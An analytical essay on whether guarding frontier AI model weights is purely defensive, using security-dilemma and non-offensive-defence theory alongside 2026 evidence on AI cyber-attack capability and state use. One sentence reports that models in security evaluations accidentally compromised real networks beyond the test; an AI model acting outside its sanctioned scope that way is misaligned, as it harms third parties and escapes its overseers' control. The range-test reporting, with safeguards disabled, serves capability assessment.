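# Why protecting a dual-use AI model cannot be a purely defensive posture

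## The objection and the doctrine of non-offensive defence

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough computing power can run the model. Companies that train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, guard these files against criminals and foreign intelligence services, and governments increasingly treat that work as a matter of national security. Both usually call it defence, which seems a natural word because securing a server injures nobody.

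The objection to calling it purely defensive runs like this:

1. Protecting the weights keeps possession of the model exclusive.
2. The model gives its possessor a capability that rivals fear.
3. A posture is purely defensive only if it protects its owner and adds nothing to the threat its owner poses to others.
4. Protecting the weights of such a model is therefore not purely defensive.

The objection draws on arguments about the security dilemma, armies that cannot attack, and international competition over AI. No single author has given it a standard form.

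Premise 3 is a strict definition. A looser one, which counted a posture as defensive whenever its owner had no plan to attack, would be useless to a worried neighbour because nearly every government says it has no such plan. Premise 2 is a factual claim that is true of some models but not others.

There is a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so preventing theft adds nothing to what the owner's model can do. It does stop a rival from using a copy to respond with the same capabilities, search the model for weaknesses, or build defences against the original owner. The argument therefore works only if a threat means one party's power to hurt another, given everything the other can do about it. If a threat is measured by the owner's equipment alone, protecting the model from theft does not increase it. Military theorists commonly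 use the first definition.

The objection can also mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that protection is not wholly defensive, because it partly serves to preserve an advantage that others fear. A single real effect of that kind proves it. A stronger claim is that protection measurably raises the threat. To support that, an objector has to estimate how far protection lengthens the owner's lead (the time a rival needs to match a capability the owner already has) and what the owner could do to the rival in the extra months. The strongest claim is that guarding a model is as provocative as building a weapon, which needs evidence of what rivals do when they learn of the guarding. An official who runs a protection programme can accept the weakest claim and change nothing, but needs to rethink the programme from the start if it provokes rivals as a new missile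 would.

### Theft, sabotage and dual use

Theft gives the thief a copy of a model and leaves the owner's copy working, while sabotage deprives the owner of a working model and gives the saboteur no new capability. Theft protection means measures that stop others from copying the weights or the research behind them. Sabotage protection means measures that stop others from damaging, corrupting or halting a model, its training or the machines that run it. Premise 1 is about exclusive possession, so it applies to theft protection. Sabotage protection keeps a model running whether or not rivals have one like it, and if it preserves a threat, it does so by taking away a rival's means of switching the model off.

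The fear in premise 2 arises because frontier models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both civilian and military purposes, or for both defence and attack. Railways were once dual-use too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reckoned that a British line to Seistan would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, while a Russian line there would give Russia a considerable offensive one. He thought that if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to be no better off, and he favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

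According to Jervis, transport links alarm neighbours more when they have no commercial value and only an army could want them. By that reasoning, the guards around a frontier model reveal little about its owner's intentions, because the owner has the same business reason to post them as any firm with trade secrets, but they don't reassure a rival either.

### The security dilemma

Premise 3 relies on the idea that one side's safety can be another side's danger, which is known as the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry that the others will attack, dominate or annihilate it. To escape the others' power, it gathers power, which makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the cycle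 has no natural stopping point. This can happen even if none of the groups is an aggressor. The results include arms races, competition for allies, and preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Jervis sharpened the idea by comparing states with householders. A person who puts bars on the windows, avoids dark streets or moves to a safer neighbourhood alarms nobody except criminals. States have few ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Between the wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid, trade to interdict or colonies to cut off. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain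 nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked that their fleet could threaten German colonies and trade in every quarrel.

Much of the dispute over AI models is about whether weight protection is more like the window bars or more like the fleet. Those who think it obviously resembles the bars risk making a mistake that Jervis illustrates with the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and a senator compared it to a law against burglary, which troubles only burglars. Jervis argues that a government that reasons this way will take any objection to its arms as proof that the objector is aggressive, and will not consider that the objector may simply be afraid.

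*Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?* (Møller, Däniker and colleagues, 1998) draws on the theorists Nicholas Wheeler and Ken Booth to describe two problems facing a rival who sees the other side's preparations. The rival must work out what the preparations are for, then choose a response. Too strong a response makes its own intentions look suspect, and too weak a response may invite attack. The book distinguishes these problems from the "defence dilemma", the danger and expense that a state's own weapons create for it regardless of what anyone else does.

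How severe the security dilemma is depends, in Jervis's theory, on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than holding one's own. Two separate questions hide in that. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, arms races follow. And if the side that strikes first does better with the forces both already have, a crisis can tip into war. The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. An advantage for the defence only eases the dilemma, Jervis holds, while a visible difference between defensive and offensive postures comes close to abolishing it, because a state can then make itself safer without making others less safe. Peaceful states can also recognise one another,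 and they get warning when a neighbour starts to buy the other sort of weapon. Putting the variables together gives four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

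Jervis places most of history in the top right cell. Attacking was usually harder than defending, but states backed their fortifications with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. He thinks it would have belonged in the bottom right if statesmen had understood their weapons, so mistaken beliefs can be enough to produce the dangerous case.

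Diplomats between the world wars argued at length over whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, for Britain, replied that many cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis sides mostly with Simon. He considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a country but cannot enter the enemy's own, and the plainest example is a fort. He thinks neighbours would have little to fear from a state that relied on fortifications, immovable artillery and just enough soldiers to staff them.

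There is good support for the ordinary description of weight protection as purely defensive. Encryption, guards and staff vetting cannot cross a frontier any more than a fort can, and Jervis counted even the hardening of nuclear missile sites as purely defensive, since it makes a first strike no easier. But the same article also describes fortifications that added to a threat. Winston Churchill reported that in 1936 the German Foreign Minister expected the countries of central Europe to feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had finished its western forts and they saw that France could no longer enter German territory. Although the forts could not move, they would take away France's means of responding to German moves in the east. In 1973 Egypt's air defences, which could only be used against aircraft that came within range, covered the battlefield for the army that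 attacked Israel.

The Washington naval agreements of 1922 are even closer to the objection, because a great power accepted limits on its own defences. Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The United States could have used an invulnerable Philippines as a secure base for cutting off Japanese shipping, so leaving the islands exposed made Japan safer. But the Americans refused to discuss limits on the defences of Hawaii, arguing that those posed no threat to Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim in the agreements as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The negotiators judged the same kind of fortification differently depending on what the fortified place would let its owner do.

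Jervis makes the general point in a passage about invulnerability, which is probably the closest the classic literature comes to the objection. A state that is hard to hurt can wait, trust others and keep few arms, which benefits everyone. But if it is hard to hurt because it is more powerful than most other states, it can exploit them from a position of safety. The invulnerability he recommends is "mostly passive", meaning that it gives the holder some protection but can't be used to menace others. This doesn't show that a guarded model is a menace, but it does show that judging whether it is one requires examining the model itself as well as the strength of its protection.

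Later writers doubt that Jervis's variables ease the security dilemma as much as he thought. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, in International Security, concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, the objection that weight protection feeds the dilemma applies to nearly everything a great power does for its safety. *Is there a meaningful offense-defense balance of technological, geographical, and human factors* accepts that the balance affects how likely and how severe conflict is, but denies that a dominant and recognisable defence lets states escape the dilemma. A Cato Institute analysis calls the distinction between offence and defence empty in computer network operations, because defenders there move into other people's systems.

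### An army that cannot attack

From the 1970s a group of researchers, most of them West German, took the more hopeful reading and tried to design whole armed forces to meet the standard in premise 3. They had in mind a Soviet invasion, which NATO planned to answer at a very early stage with deep counter-attacks into Warsaw Pact territory. Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of a series of articles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of September 1988, finds two faults in such plans. To Moscow, they looked like an aggressor's plans. And because they depended on hitting the invader before he got far into West Germany, NATO might strike first, either because it misread a signal or because its commanders thought war had become inevitable.

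Horst Afheldt, who has the best claim to have invented non-offensive defence, applied the theory of nuclear deterrence to conventional armies. He argued that an army should give its adversary neither a motive for a pre-emptive strike nor a chance of success. It should therefore be strictly and unmistakably defensive, so that it provokes no attack, and be spread over the entire country in very small units, so that it offers no target worth striking. His successors considered the rule against provocation more important, and it became the starting point for the whole school.

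The Danish peace researcher Bjørn Møller coined the name non-offensive defence. Others called the idea defensive defence, non-provocative defence or "structural inability to attack". It has an absolute and a relative definition. *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defensive Security Humanitarian Intervention and Peace Operations* (Møller, 1996) gives the absolute definition, under which a country has reached the goal when its posture and strategy give it sufficient defensive strength and no significant offensive strength. Under the relative definition, non-offensive defence is a process in which a country strengthens its defence and weakens its offence at the same time. Premise 3 uses an absolute standard. A government could fail that standard completely and still be moving in the right direction by the relative one, which will often be more useful for judging a protection programme.

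Non-offensive defence differed from both disarmament and arms control. Buzan (1987), in *Non-Provocative Defence*, explains that advocates of disarmament see weapons themselves as the problem, while proponents of non-offensive defence blamed offensive weapons and the fear of attack they provoke. These proponents were closer to arms controllers, who worry about unstable arrangements of opposing forces, but they rejected the arms controllers' belief that two offensive forces can provide security by paralysing each other.

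Møller denies that any weapon is defensive in itself, though critics often took the doctrine for a scheme to ban certain weapons. An aggressor needs anti-tank and air-defence weapons too, and a defender may need tanks. The distinction between offensive and defensive applies instead to strategies and to whole formations and postures. A strategy is offensive if it involves carrying the war to the enemy on a large scale, and defensive if it is limited to repelling an attack and restoring the situation before it. A posture is offensive if it makes an offensive strategy possible, which depends on supply, transport and personnel as much as on guns. It also depends on the opponent, since Vietnam could attack Cambodia but not China with the same army.

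Two adversaries are stable, on this view, when each is stronger in defence than the other is in attack. With D for defensive strength and O for offensive strength, the condition for states A and B is:

D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

Møller calls this condition mutual defensive superiority. It differs from balance, which Cold War negotiators spent years pursuing. If each side scores 4 for defence and 6 for offence, the two are equal, but either can overrun the other. If each scores 6 for defence and 4 for offence, they are still equal, and both are safe. Suppose A then adds three points. If A puts them into defence, its score rises to 9, each side's defence still exceeds the other's offence, and B is no easier to invade than before. If A puts them into offence, its score of 7 exceeds B's defence of 6, and B has to respond even though A's own defences have not changed. Under Premise 3, additions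 must be of the first kind only, and whether a guarded AI model counts as one depends on the model.

A well-prepared defender can also manage with less than parity. Anders Boserup, the Danish contributor to the Bulletin series, argued similarly for what Science for Peace calls "a certain kind of imbalance". He showed that neither NATO nor the Soviet bloc came close to it, because both had built forces better suited to rapid, deep attack.

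Møller expected several benefits from meeting the condition. If a state's new arms plainly cannot threaten its adversaries, the adversaries have no security reason to match them, which removes what drives the arms race. They also have no reason for a preventive attack, and in a crisis they cannot mistake the state's precautions for preparations to invade. States that do not fear each other's armies may also find it easier to cooperate on other things.

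### Designs that depend on territory

The theorists produced many designs, most of them for West Germany. In Afheldt's, a thin net of small units covered the country and wore an invader down wherever he went. A West German study group on alternative security policy, to which Møller belonged, thought a pure net too weak and proposed the "spider and web". The web is a stationary defence across the whole territory. The spiders are mobile forces, some of them armoured, that could in principle attack. The planners would make them so dependent on the web that they could move fast inside it but hardly at all beyond it. For instance, an army that relies on fuel and ammunition stored around its own country cannot go far beyond its borders.

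Members of the same group suggested that countries with long borders and few troops to cover them build strongholds around the capital and other vital areas. Fire from the strongholds would channel an attack towards the mobile forces. Other designs put all the defences at the frontier, as fortifications, fixed obstacles or a belt of automated fire. Møller counts a state with such a barrier as strictly defensive if it has no mobile land forces that could take and hold ground, even if it also has aircraft or missiles able to strike far beyond the border. People within range of the missiles might disagree, because the judgement makes sense only if the attack that matters is an invasion.

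The "missing link" design requires the least change. It leaves an otherwise offensive army almost intact but removes one component that an attack cannot do without, such as river-crossing equipment or mobile air defence. This is meant to cripple an advance while barely weakening the defence. Mikhail Gorbachev did something similar in December 1988. Science for Peace records that he withdrew assault-landing and river-crossing forces from the front line and made heavy cuts in tanks.

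Other proposals kept the same forces but changed their position or readiness. Under "disengagement", tanks would pull back from the border, leaving infantry with anti-tank weapons to hold it, so that any tank entering the tank-free zone would give warning of an attack. Armies could also "step down" by relying on reservists or by storing munitions apart from weapons. Both ideas are flawed because in a serious crisis a government may want to bring its tanks forward again for defence, which looks to the other side exactly like preparation for an attack. Møller concedes that stability may therefore require keeping the forces most capable of attack close to their fighting positions and at high readiness, with the clearly defensive ones in the rear.

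All these designs assume that the same soldiers are more effective at home than abroad. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called defence the stronger form of combat in 1832, and Møller lists reasons why it can be. Defenders have shorter supply lines and can stock ammunition in scattered depots. They can build barriers, train on the ground where they will fight, count on the population's help, and disperse more widely than an attacker can. They can also do without long-range transport, armour for moving under fire and long-range striking power, which are all expensive, and spend the savings on defence.

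According to a military rule of thumb, a prepared defender needs about a third of the attacker's strength to stop a breakthrough. Møller reports little disagreement about the ratio but a good deal about its use. It applies to single engagements, not to whole campaigns or wars. It also does not apply when the attacker achieves surprise, which NATO's planners feared most. The rule thus supports the claim that defence can be stronger locally, but it is far from proof that a country which gives up offence will be safe.

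A force that fights well only at home also visibly signals defensive intent. Jervis mentions citizen militias, which are poorly suited to conquest because their members serve briefly and mobilise slowly, and the Russian railways, whose broad gauge made it harder to supply any army that crossed the border, including Russia's. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference classed arms that could not move under their own power as usable only for defending a state's territory. In each case, a rival can see that the force would be hard to use abroad. Model weights offer no such sign, because they run as well in one suitable data centre as in another.

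### Difficulties and critics

Geography means that even armies cannot always be purely defensive. Large countries need forces that can travel long distances just to cover their own territory, and such forces can usually invade a small neighbour. The spider-and-web design helps somewhat, because Russian units that depended on a Russian web would be less mobile in Estonia than at home, but it does not make up for the difference in size between the two countries. Møller accepts that no restructuring on either side would enable the Baltic states to withstand a determined Russian attack. States in that position can acquire nuclear weapons, join an alliance or rely on guarantees of collective security. He thinks that acquiring nuclear weapons invites proliferation, and he suspects that joining an alliance reproduces the original problem on a larger scale.

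Security guarantees are hard to reconcile with non-offensive defence, because an ally who promises to come to the rescue needs forces that can travel, which the doctrine forbids. Liberating territory that an aggressor has already taken also means attacking an enemy who now has some of the advantages of defence. Møller proposes dividing the means of attack among several countries. One would contribute aircraft carriers, another fighter-bombers and another logistics, so that only the joint force could mount an offensive, but every rescue would then depend on the other members' consent.

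Air and naval forces fit poorly into non-offensive defence. The theorists gave them a supporting role because they cannot hold ground, but they multiply the power of an army that can, as Israel's victory in 1967 and Iraq's defeat in 1991 showed. Møller asked only that air forces and navies be compatible with a defensive army and left the details to other work.

Non-offensive defence would require a superpower to give up more than any other country. The Project on Defense Alternatives concluded that the first element of such a policy for a superpower should be to give up its superpower status. The United States would scrap most of its ability to project force abroad and would probably cut its armed forces to less than a third of their Cold War size. Applied strictly, the doctrine rules out almost everything a leading military power does. An objector who holds AI companies to the same standard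 should expect a government to reply that nothing else it owns meets that standard either.

The doctrine's opponents doubted that it would prevent war. In *Nonoffensive defense is overrated*, Flanagan wrote that its advocates wanted deterrence by denial alone, in which an aggressor would risk failure but not punishment on its own territory. He questioned whether that would deter anyone. According to a Science for Peace review, he also worried that a Soviet Union that had become peaceful might return to its old ways. The reviewer thought this fear self-fulfilling and answered that Moscow would need longer to rebuild an offensive army than NATO would need to adjust its defences. That answer works for tank armies, which take years to assemble in plain view, but it would fail for any capability that a state could restore quickly or in secret.

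Two contributors to the Middle East volume wrote from countries that had long planned to fight on or near their own soil. Gustav Däniker drew on Switzerland's assessment of non-offensive defence in the 1980s and judged such strategies militarily unworkable and becoming more so. Shmuel Limone, writing from an Israeli perspective, instead proposed "less offensive defence", which aims to reduce offensive capability rather than eliminate it. Møller and colleagues summarise his proposal as smaller forces at lower readiness, together with political steps to make defence establishments more transparent.

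In *Ameliorating the security dilemma*, Butfoy criticised the theory behind non-offensive defence as abstract and mechanistic because it treated the security dilemma as a product of the structure of the international system. He argued that the dilemma applies only to some states at some periods and depends on politics, so governments would do better to build agreements that also change perceptions. He saw very limited scope for turning the doctrine into policy. Buzan was more optimistic, and argued in a later article that non-offensive defence could resolve many of the defence questions Japan faced after the Cold War.

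Events partly support both of them. The Soviet Union endorsed the idea in 1986 and 1987, and the mandate for the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe adopted its central aim, to reduce the capability for "surprise attack and large-scale offensive action". The resulting treaty of 1990 cut tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters. By then the eastern bloc was collapsing, and politics had changed so much that the military arrangement hardly mattered. So governments turned part of the doctrine into policy, but nobody learned whether it would have kept the peace between two blocs that still feared each other.

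Another criticism applies to premise 3. If offensiveness depends on who is judging, as some analysts concluded, then no posture is purely defensive and the standard is meaningless. Møller calls this a logical fallacy. Whether a posture threatens anyone does depend on place and period. Armoured divisions meant invasion in central Europe, while Japan had little reason to fear North Korean tanks because a sea lay between them. But once the circumstances are fixed, he argues, experts can compare two postures and agree on which is more suitable for aggression, and their judgement can be refuted like any other factual claim. His test compares postures with a particular adversary in mind. Applying it to a guarded AI model would mean comparing the owner's position with and without the protection, and asking which a named rival has more reason to fear.

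## Establish what the guarded model can do

That comparison is worth making only if the model gives its owner some means of hurting the rival, as premise 2 holds. The premise is false for most AI models. The owner of a system that sorts photographs, for example, can guard it closely without alarming foreign governments. For the strongest models of late 2026, there is real evidence for it, most of it about breaking into computers. An assessor can treat this evidence as a military analyst would treat trials of a new aircraft, by asking what the model did, under what conditions, and who would operate it.

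### Why one set of weights serves both sides

Attack and defence in computer networks both begin with flaws. A flaw is a mistake in a program, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. Suppose an analyst points a model at a company's email software:

1. The model reads the code, or probes the running system, and guesses where a mistake might be.
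2. It builds an input that ought to trigger the mistake and tries it. Most guesses fail at this point.
3. A guess that succeeds yields a working demonstration of the flaw. Attackers need one to get in, and defenders need one to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.
4. A defender writes a correction, called a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else, and gets every user to install it. An attacker turns the demonstration into a reliable tool, called an exploit, enters the system and moves on to more valuable machines.

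Much of the scarce skill goes into the first three steps, which are the same for both users. Either user can therefore use the same weights without altering them.

Defenders already use models this way. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used frontier models to check its own cloud systems and found settings that needed fixing. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers), some of them decades old. It then set up Project Glasswing, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes as a scheme for technology vendors to use the model to find and fix such bugs. By November the effect on patching was clear. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched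 more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Attackers and defenders do different things at the fourth step, and Dave Chismon, one of Horne's senior colleagues, thinks this step favours the attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Thousands of organisations have to test, approve and install a patch, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was.

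The record of attacks is less alarming than that reasoning suggests. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that the attackers relied largely on cheap open models or illegally resold access. Most of the visible harm therefore doesn't depend on the best models that companies keep under guard. A state using such a model for careful espionage, however, would try to keep its attacks out of this record.

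Exclusive possession of the model matters because the owner chooses what to do with each flaw it finds. A government with sole access to a list of flaws can patch its own systems and leave a rival's unpatched. But a rival with an equally good model can find the same flaws and fix them.

### The December 2026 range test

AISI produced the strongest public evidence of what these models can do in an attack. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of a test on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says the test was meant to find out whether a model can, by itself, discover and exploit a way into a company network whose builders have planned for likely threats and planted no way in. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find. It spent five months building and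 securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The institute ran three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
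| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At prices like that, cost would hardly limit how many networks a state could try at once.

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a public version refuse such work. AISI warns that the results therefore do not reflect public use. This caveat is very important to anyone worried about what a paying customer could do, but much less so to a rival state, because the models' owner can remove the safeguards for itself or its government.

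Two other conditions do weaken the result. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and alert staff would have had fifteen hours to notice them. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of its scale, and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* bears on the first, and reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges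 graded Easy, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The grading is evidently rough, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither solved any in the top grade, Elite.

During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally compromised real networks outside the test, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

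An assessor can conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into many well-kept company networks cheaply and without help, but nobody has published evidence that it could do the same to a military network that defenders are monitoring. The finding will also go out of date quickly. In April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Seven months later a model beat a hardened network every time, so a judgement in spring that a model posed little threat would have needed revising by winter.

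A rival also has less to fear from a capability it can easily obtain itself. The most capable models still seem to be ahead on the hardest work. TechInformed reports a comparison on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained full control in none of them, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

### The cryptography statement

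In December 2026, two companies announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. Such a weakness affects everyone who relies on the encryption, while breaking into a network affects one victim at a time.

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had discovered, during tests of models it had not released, flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical, so patching individual programs will not remove them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They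 also tightened security around their most capable models and brought their own move to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027.

Official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA issued the other by itself, and warned in it of a "significant threat" to the cryptography that keeps sensitive information secret. Both could be true if the danger is to a few well-protected secrets and not to ordinary users, but the agencies have not explained the difference. Britain's cyber agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK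 cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

This episode is better evidence for premise 2 than the range test, because the algorithms protect real systems. The American government knows which algorithms are weak, while rivals such as China and Russia know only that some are. If the weaknesses allow decryption, an intelligence service might be able to read messages it has already intercepted from a rival and stored, even after the rival changes its encryption. The guarded material now includes the findings as well as the model's weights, and a page of mathematics is far easier to steal than a frontier model.

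The same statement also gives good reason to be reassured. The companies and the NSA told the whole world to change its encryption, whereas a government bent on exploiting the weaknesses would have wanted them kept secret. Anyone can adopt the replacement because its specifications are public. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories will make similar discoveries. A suspicious rival will notice that the warning came only after American officials had learned the details, but the rival still received it.

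### Evidence of state use

A capability in a company's laboratory threatens a rival state mainly if a government can use it. The evidence that a government can do so ranges from signed orders to remarks by unnamed officials.

In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. One of the projects he launched is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets. The memorandum shows what the department wants from frontier models, but not whether any unit has carried out the orders.

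*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how a unit run jointly by the NCSC and the science department is exploring the use of frontier models to protect public bodies.

Evidence that American intelligence uses a frontier model is weaker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, cited two unnamed sources saying that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said that use was spreading more widely within the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. Anthropic considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release, so it had limited access to about 40 organisations, of which it had named only 12. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. Three days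 earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported, again from unnamed sources, that the White House was discussing wider federal use with Anthropic.

Even if the report is right, it doesn't show how the NSA uses the model. Other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. But the NSA both protects American government secrets and collects foreign ones, so a rival cannot assume its use is defensive just because a defender would also want the tool. An assessor should record this as a credible report of use for an unknown purpose.

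The dispute behind the "blacklist" in those headlines reveals more than the leaks do. In contract talks early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off, and to force the Pentagon's suppliers to do the same, by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic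 had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute gives a foreign government only partial reassurance. Anthropic refused its own government two military and intelligence uses and kept refusing even though this hurt the company, so the US government cannot automatically use an American model however it likes. But the government treated the refusal as a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted its argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was such a risk. A rival would therefore be unwise to count on a supplier's usage policy as a lasting restraint.

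### Economic advantage

The premise could also rest on wealth, since a richer rival can afford more of everything. Measured gains from AI are real but modest compared with the forecasts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), found that an early AI assistant raised the number of problems that customer support agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. That gain is valuable to a company but gives a foreign state no reason to feel endangered. The explosive growth that some forecasters expect from much more capable systems might alarm a state, but it is doubtful that even this would give a rival military power over a nuclear-armed country.

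### What a lead buys against a nuclear state

The political scientist James Fearon makes the best case for doubt in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He deliberately considers AI ranging from current models to systems far beyond human ability, and argues that none of it is likely to change the central fact of the nuclear age, that nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities without first defeating each other's armies.

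His example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, and its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its overwhelming superiority, has no noticeable ability to make it stop building them. By the same logic, a country that used AI to grow enormously rich would gain little ability to take territory from a nuclear state.

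To change this, an AI system would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to eliminate the rival's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. The attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and Fearon doubts that any system, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the odds. The target could also add decoys to make this harder. A cyber attack might disable the target's command systems for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons, and the target could isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks.

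Fearon thinks defence is even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could also smuggle bombs into an enemy's country or release them from underwater vehicles near the enemy's ports. Russia has already built a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict since then to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win by accepting more risk than a stronger one. A lead in AI would therefore give only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed state on matters it considers vital.

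The evidence of 2026 does not refute him. Zero Energy imitated a company network, not a nuclear command system. The cryptographic weaknesses are more relevant to his argument, because he relied partly on strong encryption to keep nuclear communications safe. But he proposed combining it with printed tables of random codes, which do not depend on the same mathematics. The weaknesses also do not affect the post-quantum standards.

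His argument has limits. He accepts that AI could help a state seize or hold territory of marginal value, even against a nuclear power. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems might fight conventional wars much more effectively, at least for a time, though he does not know whether this capability is realistic. He also expects any weakening of second-strike forces to set off costly and possibly dangerous efforts to restore them. And most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the argument applies to them only if an ally's nuclear weapons protect them.

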